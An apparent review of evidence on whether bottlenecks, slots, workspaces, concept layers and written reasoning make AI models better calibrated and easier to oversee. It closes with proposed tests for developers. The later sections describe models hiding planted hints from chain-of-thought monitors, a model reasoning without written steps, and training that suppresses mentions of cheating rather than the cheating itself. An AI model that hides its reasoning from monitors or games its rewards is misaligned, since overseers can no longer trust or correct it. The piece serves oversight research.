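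A fitted temperature might still have done worse in that comparison. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that temperature scaling and similar corrections improve the calibration of current image models on familiar data and under mild corruption, but stop helping as the shift becomes more severe. The corrected models had a higher ECE than the uncorrected ones on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, and also on ImageNet-V2, a much milder shift. An architecture has the most room to improve on temperature scaling under severe shift, where the comparison with a bottleneck is missing.

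### Distance from a codebook

Later work on the information bottleneck has focused on the uncertainty score. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reference distribution with a codebook of several reference distributions. Training moves each input's distribution of codes towards the nearest entries in the codebook, and the distance between that distribution and the codebook is the uncertainty score.

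Suppose half of the training pictures have codes centred on 0 and the other half on 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. The single bell curve that best fits both groups is centred on 3, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions, the training pictures are 1.15 from this curve, while an unfamiliar picture centred on 3 is only 0.70 from it, so the unfamiliar picture would look more normal than the training pictures. With two codebook entries, at 0 and 6, the training pictures have a distance close to zero and the unfamiliar one has a distance of 4.5.

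The main test used networks trained on CIFAR-10, with ten runs of each. It measured how well each network's score detected pictures from two other datasets. One contains photographs of house numbers. The other, CIFAR-100, is much more similar to the training pictures.

| Network | House numbers, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 0.970 | 0.916 |
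| Plain variational bottleneck | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| Bottleneck with codebook | 0.986 | 0.922 |

Both bottleneck networks have eight-number codes and ten reference distributions, and both were right 95.9% of the time. Their sizes differ by only 72 parameters out of 36.5 million. The narrow code can't explain the codebook network's success, because the plain bottleneck network had an equally narrow code and did far worse than a network with no bottleneck. The difference must come from how the codebook network learns its reference distributions and measures distance from them. The result also suggests that the rate's success on clothing pictures doesn't extend to photographs, although Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained the plain bottleneck network only for comparison and may have tuned it less.

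The codebook distance was fairly good at detecting the network's own mistakes. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.951 for the ensemble. On ImageNet it was 0.868, compared with 0.861 for the ensemble. Part of that lead may come from an extra term in the ImageNet training, which pushes misclassified training pictures away from the codebook and so trains the score to detect mistakes. The ensemble was more accurate (78.4% against 76.1%), so the two AUROCs were measured on different sets of mistakes.

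Apostolopoulou and colleagues call this measure "calibration AUROC", but it measures ranking. They chose not to report ECE because the decoder doesn't use the distance to compute the predicted probabilities. A picture far from every codebook entry can therefore still receive a confidence of 0.99. They did not build a decoder that uses the distance, leaving that for future work.

### Slots that detect unfamiliar pictures

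Slots offer another source of warnings, because an unfamiliar scene may contain an odd mixture of familiar things. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, divide a picture among six slots, classify each slot separately, and add up the slots' logits for the overall answer. They then check whether the combination of labels occurred in a training picture, with the same number of slots for each label. The score for familiarity depends on the result:

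- If all the slots agree on one label, the score is the overall confidence multiplied by the highest confidence of any slot.
- If the slots give two labels in a known combination, with top confidences p₁ and p₂, the score is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).
- If the combination is new, the score is just the highest confidence of any slot.

When the top confidences are 0.7 and 0.4, a known combination scores 0.82 and a new one scores 0.70. The lower score marks the new combination as more suspicious.

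Dai and colleagues trained the method on ImageNet and tested it on five sets of unfamiliar pictures. With features from a standard vision transformer, its mean AUROC was 0.860, compared with 0.839 for the best of nine other methods. With DINOv2 features, it was 0.878, compared with 0.870. The lead with DINOv2 is small, and on the set whose classes most resemble ImageNet's, another method, which collects information from the test pictures as they arrive, scored higher (0.762 against 0.721).

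The ablation, on 200 ImageNet classes, supports the idea that binding matters. With slots trained only to classify, a standard confidence score had an AUROC of 0.908, and using label combinations lowered it to 0.894. Also training the slots to reconstruct the image features, which keeps them attached to objects, raised the standard score's AUROC to 0.928, and label combinations raised it further to 0.937. About two thirds of the gain from 0.908 to 0.937 came from better slots and one third from the combinations. Performance peaked at six slots and fell sharply with more, probably because extra slots split objects into pieces.

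The labels are often wrong. In a photograph of a dog, slots that covered the background produced the labels "slug" and "stick insect". The method can still work if similar backgrounds produce the same wrong labels in training and testing, but then it relies more on recurring patterns of labels than on which objects appear together.

A good detector should also accept familiar objects that look different. When Dai and colleagues added corrupted pictures, artistic renderings and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the familiar set, the mean AUROC fell to 0.732 and 0.774. Both scores were still higher than any competing method's, but they show that the method often fails to distinguish a new appearance from a new kind of object.

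The paper gives one example of better confidence, a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea. The ordinary network labelled it "dog" with 52.9% confidence, and the slot version lowered this to 20.8%. One picture can't establish calibration, and lower confidence isn't always an improvement. The slot version also gave several labels to more than half of the ordinary test pictures. If disagreement between slots lowers confidence on those too, the network could become underconfident when it is right. An ECE on the ordinary pictures would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

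### Phua's confidence experiment

The most striking result on confidence in workspace models comes from Phua, whose gridworld agents can have a self-model that compresses a summary of the workspace and other internal signals. An agent saw one of two cues, blurred by noise, and moved to one of two zones to report which cue it had seen. On half of the trials, it then stated its confidence. Confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which scored +1 if the report was right and −1 if it was wrong. Anything lower counted as declining to bet.

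Across 20 training runs, agents with the self-model reported the right cue 88.5% of the time, and their confidence separated right reports from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92. When Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros, accuracy was 88.2%, but AUROC fell to exactly 0.50 in every run.

The collapse follows largely from the wiring, and any network would lose its confidence signal if the only input carrying it were removed. The part of the network that produces the confidence score receives only the self-model's output, while the part that chooses actions receives input directly from the workspace. With only zeros as input, the confidence score was nearly the same every time, about 0.54. Every comparison between a right and a wrong report was then a tie, and ties count half, so AUROC had to be 0.50.

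With the self-model on but the workspace off, AUROC was 0.492, about chance, so the self-model depends on the contents of the workspace to judge a report. The self-model's vector also predicted correctness about five AUROC points better than a standard statistical compression of the same size, which is some evidence that it had learned which signals matter for confidence. A separate self-model may not be necessary, though. In one run where the self-model's confidence stayed near chance, a simple linear read-out of the workspace did better. The experiment did not include an agent whose confidence output reads the workspace directly and is also trained to predict mistakes.

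AUROC doesn't measure calibration, although Phua describes the result as a loss of "metacognitive calibration". With the self-model removed, confidence was about 0.54 and accuracy 0.88, so ECE was about 0.34. AUROC doesn't determine how well an agent bets, either. An agent that always states a confidence of 0.54 has the same AUROC as one that always states 0.49, but the first always bets and earns about 0.76 per wager, while the second never bets and earns nothing. Every agent in the comparison has a workspace, so the experiment can't show whether a workspace improves confidence estimates.

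### An auditor that knows when a source is unreliable

*Audited calibration under regime shift as a computational test of support-structured broadcast* (Walsh, 2026) starts from a different proposal, that a workspace could broadcast a short summary of how reliable the evidence is along with the content. Another part of the system, the auditor, would use the summary to set the confidence.

The test is a simulation without a neural network. A hidden state is 0 or 1, and two channels each report it with random noise. Both channels normally have noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, but 30% of the time the second channel goes bad and its noise rises to 2.0. The system converts each reading y into log-odds for state 1,

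(2y − 1) / (2σ²)

and adds the two. It always assumes that σ is 0.7. If the second channel reads 2, the system counts 3.06 log-odds in favour of state 1, when in the bad condition the reading is worth only 0.375. It is therefore badly overconfident whenever the channel is bad.

Walsh compared three ways of turning the total into confidence. The first uses the total unchanged. The second rescales it by one number fitted to all the training data, which amounts to temperature scaling. The third, the auditor, uses a separate number for each condition. All three produce the same initial decisions, which are 79.4% accurate overall and 68.1% accurate in the bad condition.

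| Confidence rule | ECE, all trials | ECE, bad channel | Extra readings requested, all trials | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.0638 | 0.2099 | 30% | 0.686 |
| One temperature | 0.0544 | 0.1285 | 56% | 0.702 |
| Auditor | 0.0024 | 0.0077 | 48% | 0.695 |

The auditor nearly eliminated the calibration error, but Walsh told it which condition was in force, which a deployed system would not know. With that information, fitting one temperature per condition is bound to work well. The hard part in practice is recognising an unreliable source from the evidence alone, which Walsh leaves for future work. The simulation also has no limited channel and no competition to write to it, so it tests the value of sharing a reliability signal rather than that of a workspace.

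The same signal would be more useful if the system also used it to make decisions. A rule that weighted the bad channel correctly would be right about 77.5% of the time in the bad condition, up from 68.1%. The experiment doesn't allow this, to keep accuracy equal.

Another reason for caution is that the auditor had far better calibration than the single temperature but a slightly lower payoff, as the last column shows. The system earned +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and when its confidence was below 0.8 it could take a second pair of readings for a deduction of 0.05. The single temperature made the system underconfident when both channels were good, so it took extra readings in about 62% of those trials, compared with 33% for the auditor, and the benefit of those readings outweighed the deduction. Good calibration improves decisions only if the threshold for acting is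 also well chosen. *MICE for CATs* (2025), a study of AI agents that use software tools, accordingly scores confidence by the value of the decisions it leads to as well as by its calibration error.

### What researchers have measured on modular models

The largest modular networks in use are mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router selects a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. These models provide evidence about selection but not about bottlenecks, because the experts don't communicate through a narrow channel.

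In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions, including one fairly closely matched pair. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token, was better calibrated (ECE) than Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model of about the same total size with similar training. Its confidence also better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). The researchers say that more such pairs are needed. A second language model rated confidence by judging how tentative each answer sounded, so the gain may partly reflect a difference in style. Across all 80 models, ECE and AUROC were almost uncorrelated on this measure.

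Other studies change how the router works while keeping the rest of the model. In *Variational Routing* (2026), the Granite model had an ECE of 0.252 on commonsense questions with a standard router. Treating the routing as uncertain lowered it to 0.015. This resembles the noisy code, except that the noise is in the router. The comparison is well matched because both versions use the same experts. However, the paper's temperature baseline lowered Granite's accuracy from 74.6% to 71.6%. Ordinary temperature scaling divides the final logits by a constant, which can't change accuracy, so the temperature probably acted on the router. We therefore don't know how much of the gain ordinary temperature scaling would have matched. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related correction after training and reports an ECE of 3.0% and 7.2% on two reasoning benchmarks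 for Qwen1.5-MoE, the lowest of the methods it compared. Both papers suggest that a standard router can leave a model overconfident and that better treatment of uncertainty can fix this, but neither tests whether dividing a model into experts improves calibration.

*Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (Huang, 2026) builds the confidence measure into the modules. An input passes through a sequence of experts, each of which adds a positive amount of evidence for every class. With K classes and a running total α_k for each, the predicted probability of a class is α_k divided by the sum of all the totals, and the uncertainty is K divided by that sum. Suppose three classes start at 1 each, giving an uncertainty of 1. The first expert adds 4, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the first class a probability of 0.63 and reduces the uncertainty to 0.38. The second expert favors the second class instead, adding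 0.5, 4 and 0.5. The first two classes now have a probability of 0.42 each, but the uncertainty has fallen further, to 0.23.

Huang proves that the total evidence rises with every step, so this measure of uncertainty falls even when the experts disagree. The predicted probabilities do respond to disagreement and could still be well calibrated. But a network without routing can count evidence the same way, so a fair test of the modular structure would need one as its control.

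There appears to be no published ECE for models with slots or shared workspaces, on either familiar or shifted data. Existing models could provide the first measurements. For slots, researchers could use the question-answering transformers that Kapl and colleagues trained with and without them, fit a temperature for each on familiar combinations of properties, and compare their ECE on new combinations, ideally between versions of equal accuracy. For workspaces, they could compare random and learned input weights in the system of Bertin-Johannet and colleagues, fitting a temperature for each on clean inputs and measuring ECE on corrupted ones. Any difference in ECE between the two would come from the selector.

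## What follows for choosing architectures with alignment in mind

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals its designers intended, including in situations they didn't foresee. A developer might hope that a bottleneck would give people one place to read what information the system is using, provide a confidence score the system can use to decide when to ask for help, and keep the system's behaviour reliable in new conditions.

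### Asking for help and behaving well in new conditions

A confidence score used to decide when to ask for help has to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and people have time to check 200. If the 200 answers with the lowest scores include 70 of the mistakes, 30 remain among the 800 unchecked answers, an error rate of 3.75%. If the score is unrelated to which answers are wrong, checking 200 catches about 20 mistakes, and the error rate among the unchecked answers stays at about 10%.

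There is little evidence that bottlenecks improve confidence scores. A network with a variational bottleneck was no better than an ordinary network at detecting its own mistakes, and the studies that found better calibration did not compare bottlenecks with temperature scaling. Phua's agents judged their own reports well, but they used a separate module that had learned to predict mistakes, which a developer could also add to an ordinary network.

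The evidence on new conditions is better, but most of it has little bearing on alignment. Slots help with new textures and lighting in uncrowded scenes, and some modular networks cope better with longer sequences. Those experiments measured accuracy or task success, not whether a system kept to its intended goal. If a robot arm has learned to pick up the wrong object, gripping reliably under new lighting won't correct that. Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing good behaviour when they trained a model on reflections. The training made it more honest, but the model was an ordinary transformer.

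### Three channels a person could read

More recent evidence supports using a readable channel. The channel can be a learned workspace, a set of named concepts, or written reasoning.

A learned workspace holds unlabelled vectors. Researchers have to work out what they mean, as He and Wu did by moving messages between inputs, or translate them into words with a tool such as the lens of Gurnee and colleagues. But when Huang and Wang applied a similar lens to pictures, the same uninformative words tended to rank highest for different images, with the object's name further down. They corrected for this by subtracting the average state over a set of reference photographs. Without that correction, an observer might wrongly conclude that the network hadn't recognised the object.

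Named concepts remove the need to work out what a network's internal variables mean. In a concept-bottleneck model, one part of the network scores the input on concepts that people have named in advance, and another part computes the answer from those scores alone. A restaurant-review classifier might score each review on "overpriced" and "generous portions", then add up the scores using learned weights. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied the idea to protein language models. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) converted Llama3-8B, an existing language model with 8 billion parameters, into a concept-bottleneck model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size, Steerling-8B, with 33,732 named concepts from the start.

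A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that long computations in a transformer have to pass through this text. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result from layer 30 can reach layer 5 at a later position only if the model writes it down as a token. In a model with 32 layers, a chain of 100 steps that each take one layer needs four passes, so the model must write down intermediate results at least three times. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision can hold 65,536 bits.

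People can usually understand a model's written reasoning because models learn to write from human language. But Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to write steps down and merely tending to. It needs to on hard tasks, because it has no other way to hold its intermediate results. On easier tasks it could do without the text, and training could remove the habit. Even on hard tasks, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

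| Channel | What a reader sees | What can go around it | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace added by design | Vectors without labels | Work that one module does alone | Small networks |
| J-space in an ordinary model | Lists of words | The 90% or more of activity outside it | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Named concepts | Scores with labels | Unnamed units and leftover activity | 8 billion parameters |
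| Written reasoning | Sentences | Anything short enough for one pass | Leading commercial models |

### When information goes around the channel

Observing a channel is informative only if the system's decisions depend on what passes through it. Residual connections, which nearly all transformers have, make this hard to ensure because they add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. If the vector (3, 1) enters a layer and the layer produces (0.5, 0), the next layer receives (3.5, 1). Even if a designer narrowed that layer until it passed a single number, the residual connection would still carry the original (3, 1) past it.

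The shared workspace of Goyal and colleagues also adds its broadcast to each module's existing state, so it limits the information that modules exchange but not the information each one holds. An observer who reads only the workspace can therefore miss anything that a module computes by itself. In He and Wu's model, for example, erasing every message left nearly all the answers correct.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses the requirement for written reasoning as a quantity,

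I(Z; O | X)

where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. It measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals, and monitoring can't succeed if it is zero. Suppose the prompt leaves a yes-or-no answer at even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always makes one answer 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplies 0.53. If the odds stay even, it supplies nothing, however sensible it looks. A positive value isn't enough in practice, because a real monitor may fail to extract what an ideal one could.

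Concept-bottleneck language models have a bypass by design. A short list of concepts can't carry the grammar and detail that writing needs, so Sun and colleagues placed a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer and connected both to the output. To stop the unnamed units from duplicating the concepts, they trained a classifier to identify the concept from those units, while training the units to prevent it from doing so. They then set one concept's score high and the rest to zero, and checked whether the model wrote text matching that concept. The table gives the results as percentages.

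| Text | Categories | Concept read correctly, no removal | Text follows the setting, no removal | Text follows the setting, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.8 | 57 | 82 |
| Business reviews | 2 | 98.3 | 69 | 95 |
| News | 4 | 94.2 | 52 | 85 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 99.3 | 21 | 76 |

Without the removal step, the concept scores identified the category of an encyclopedia entry almost perfectly, but changing them redirected the text only 21% of the time, compared with the 7% expected by chance. The scores had some influence, but the model largely didn't use them. Being able to read the right category from a channel is therefore no evidence that the model relies on that channel.

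Steerling-8B has a subtler bypass. Madsen and colleagues split the network's final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model finds during training, and ε is the remainder. Each token's score is then an exact sum of contributions from the three parts. Because the parts always add up to h, the module blocks nothing after training. It decomposes the vector, and randomly dropping ε during training encourages a cleaner decomposition.

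On their measure, concepts supplied 87.6% of the output before instruction tuning and 89.3% after it. Both figures include the unnamed concepts, which a person can't read directly. The measure also adds up absolute values. If k contributes 4 to a token's score, u contributes −4 and ε contributes 1, the concepts' measured share is 8/9, or 89%, even though k and u cancel and the net score comes entirely from ε.

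Training a smaller version of the model without ε lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so removing ε eliminated nearly half of the model's gain over guessing.

### When a concept means more than its name

A named concept can also encode information that its name doesn't indicate, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Changing the concept's score would have the predicted effect on the output, so a test that only edits the concept wouldn't detect the leakage, but the label would mislead anyone who read it.

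Sun and colleagues' review classifier may contain a real example. They had ChatGPT propose concepts for each class of review and trained the concept scores on automatic labels. They then set a label to zero whenever its concept belonged to a different class from the review. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, a favourable review that complains about the price is labelled zero for "overpriced". This correction raised accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points on average over four datasets, but it also makes the "overpriced" score partly a measure of whether the review is negative.

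Switching that score off changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews described something as overpriced. It may have misjudged the other 564, or the score may have carried information about something besides price in those cases.

Bypass and leakage need different tests. A lesion test checks for bypass by cutting the channel, and it should measure how well the system still performs its task, not just indicators of access to the workspace. In Phua's agents, those indicators stayed similar as long as some slots worked, although accuracy had already collapsed when half of them were off. A leakage test tries to recover a concept from outside its channel, or something unrelated from inside it, and it needs a flexible classifier because a linear one can miss the leak. For example, an unnamed unit might be 0 when a concept is absent,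 and 1 or −1 with equal chance when it is present. The unit has no linear correlation with the concept, yet its square reveals the concept exactly. The training penalty that separates named from unnamed concepts in Steerling-8B covers only linear dependence, which suits its purpose of dividing up the output scores but can't rule out a nonlinear copy.

### How well written reasoning holds up

Researchers test written reasoning by planting an influence and checking whether a monitor can find it in the text. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a user's guess that happened to be right. A second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning and flagged it if it relied on the hint. Their score is

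score = min( F / R, 1 ), with R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of right answers with and without the hint, and F is the share of right answers with the hint that the monitor flags. If a model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 50% without, R is 0.375. A monitor that flags 30% of those right answers scores 0.8. One that flags everything scores 1, so the score needs a separate check for false alarms.

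A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing anything. Wang and colleagues varied the number of loops in two small models without changing their weights, and told them to hide the hint. When the loops doubled from four to eight, the smaller model's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. It changed little on the other five tasks. Changes in accuracy did not explain the drops. However, eight loops is twice the models' default, and looped models in general were no harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth, though this last comparison is less controlled because the models also differ in training data.

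More worryingly, Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found GPT-6 Astra substantially less monitorable through its written reasoning than earlier models, and that other researchers found it could solve complex reasoning problems with no written steps. As models do more reasoning in a single forward pass, fewer tasks require written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for developers to measure which dangerous capabilities a model keeps without its written reasoning, which is in effect a lesion test.

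*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easier-to-run check, in which a language model rates how legible the reasoning is and how fully it covers the steps to the answer. This can detect reasoning that has become gibberish or started to skip steps, but it can't show whether a clear and complete argument had anything to do with the decision.

### How training changes what a channel reports

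Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks and mentions it in its reasoning each time. A developer penalises every mention, and mentions fall to 2% of tasks. The model may be cheating less, or it may just be writing about it less, and the developer can only find out which by measuring cheating separately from the reasoning.

Developers can apply this pressure unintentionally. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding short reasoning can remove steps a monitor needs, and that rewarding pleasant final answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks may favour models whose reasoning reveals less. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies the opposite pressure, training models to be easier to monitor. For the same reason, a developer who does this needs a monitor and tasks that were not used in the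 training.

When a model computes its output from its scores for named concepts, ordinary language training encourages it to pack extra information into those scores, because doing so can improve text prediction. Madsen and colleagues counter this by replacing the predicted scores with the true labels part of the time. In a small version of the model, keeping the replacement rate at 50% gave a rating of about 3.7 out of 5 for how well each concept's favoured words matched its name, while lowering the rate to zero gave about 2.6. The model's general ability did not change, so the usual benchmarks would not have shown the difference.

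Later training can also undo earlier work. Instruction tuning raised the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts in Steerling-8B from 1.55 to 2.86, although the match between words and names improved slightly. Any check a developer had made before instruction tuning would then have been out of date.

### What the bottleneck costs

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard information that the chosen concepts don't cover. The largest tests, on models with 8 billion parameters, had mixed results.

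Sun and colleagues compared their model with a version of Llama3-8B fine-tuned on the same text. They used another copy of Llama3-8B to measure the perplexity of each model's writing, where lower means more predictable. Their model's perplexity was higher than the fine-tuned model's on business reviews (13.0 versus 6.6), news (18.3 versus 12.5) and film reviews (116.2 versus 84.7), but lower on encyclopedia entries (37.6 versus 41.5). They consider the two models similar, since broken text can score around 500. Still, nearly doubling the perplexity on business reviews is a real drawback, and perplexity is only a rough guide to quality because repetitive text can also be predictable.

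Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Two older open models of about the same size scored 48.2% and 49.3%, and four others scored between 60.0% and 67.3%. All six used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Steerling-8B's gap to the top four comes from its concept module and how much from less training. Separating the two would require an otherwise identical model without the module, and none exists.

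Madsen and colleagues did train matched pairs at smaller sizes, and conclude that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. The smallest pairs are a poor guide to larger models, because the concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling-8B. More importantly, all of these models kept ε, so the small performance loss is for a module that lets everything through. The HellaSwag result suggests that a strict bottleneck would reduce performance considerably more.

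The tradeoff is different for written reasoning, which developers use anyway because it improves performance on hard problems. To protect it, they would have to give up architectures that reason without writing out their steps, and these may turn out to be faster or more capable.

### Cheaper ways to the same ends

Most of the benefits that a bottleneck promises have a cheaper rival that leaves the architecture alone.

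| Aim | Cheaper means | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Temperature scaling | Very effective on familiar data, weak under severe shift |
| Spotting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs | An ensemble | Better than the plain variational bottleneck, but a codebook bottleneck did better on unfamiliar pictures |
| Reading internal content | Probes | Need no retraining, but each covers one property |
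| Holding up under new conditions | More varied data | Large gains on new combinations in ordinary networks, at the price of covering many of them |

The second row contains the strongest case for a bottleneck, because the codebook design of Apostolopoulou and colleagues needs only one network, while the ensemble they compared it with needs five.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the internal state of a trained network. Madsen and colleagues object that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. They cite earlier studies in which probes succeeded on randomised word vectors, or stopped working when the subject of the text changed. The objection is sound, but it also applies to built-in concepts. The encyclopedia model's scores identified categories correctly 99.3% of the time, yet the model mostly ignored them. In both cases, a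 researcher has to change the internal state and watch the output to find out whether the network uses the information.

Once that test is in place, the choice depends on how many properties the developer wants to detect. For a few kinds of behaviour, the developer can label examples of each and train probes quickly. Steerling-8B required concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of training text, but it covers tens of thousands of concepts.

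### Building structure in or inspecting what training produces

Advocates of building structure into networks argue that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being understandable. Two training runs can reach the same accuracy with different internal workings, so an explanation of one model may not fit the next. A fixed list of concepts gives every version the same interface. Madsen and colleagues also found that their measures of interpretability improved as models grew. If that trend continues, waiting until after training would miss the best chance to shape what a model learns.

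Steering Steerling-8B through the interface has not yet been shown to work better than prompting. Adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state initially failed to activate about a third of the less common concepts at any strength, so the researchers had to train the model to respond. After that training, steering scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, up from 1.02. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before the training.

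One argument for inspecting ordinary models is that training already makes parts of them readable. Gurnee and colleagues found concepts that people can name and change, and written reasoning has exposed real misbehaviour, such as plans to exploit flaws in a task. Inspection also works on the most capable models, which pose the greatest risks and on which nobody has tested a concept bottleneck. But nothing guarantees that the next model will be as easy to read, and GPT-6 Astra suggests that it may not be. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider how readable a new architecture's models will be before adopting it. They also warn against preserving the visibility of written reasoning regardless of the trade-offs, since directly supervising a model's reasoning might improve its behaviour enough to outweigh the lost visibility.

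On present evidence, inspection is the better default for large general-purpose models. A strict bottleneck makes more sense for a narrow task, such as sorting documents by stated criteria, when the relevant concepts are known and some loss of accuracy is acceptable. A bottleneck that information can bypass is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because it needs the same tests as an ordinary model.

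### Tests to require before choosing a bottleneck

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, including that the written reasoning exists and is necessary for complex tasks. A developer can ask similar questions of any channel. Before adopting a bottleneck for safety reasons, it should require at least these tests:

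1. Cut the channel and measure the behaviour of concern. If the channel is supposed to reveal planning for a cyberattack, the system should be unable to plan one without it. A drop in average accuracy is not enough.
2. Replace the channel's content with content from another input, and check that the output follows. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.
3. Search for leakage in both directions with a flexible classifier, on inputs where the named concept and its usual companions come apart, such as favourable reviews that complain about the price.
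4. Plant a known influence and see whether a monitor finds it, including when the system has instructions to hide it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains why this means running the same problem with and without the influence: the target is an outcome that would not have happened otherwise. The test should count false alarms. It should also use separate responses for choosing the problems and for scoring them, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does with 30 responses for each version of a problem. Otherwise chance differences inflate the result.
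5. Repeat these tests after every stage of training, with at least one monitor that had no influence on the training.
6. Compare the system under unfamiliar conditions with a matched control, and give the control a fitted temperature, probes and, where the budget allows, an ensemble or more varied data.
7. Measure the cost with every bypass closed, at a size close to the one intended for use. If the developer has to reopen a bypass to recover performance, the first four tests need running again on the reopened version.
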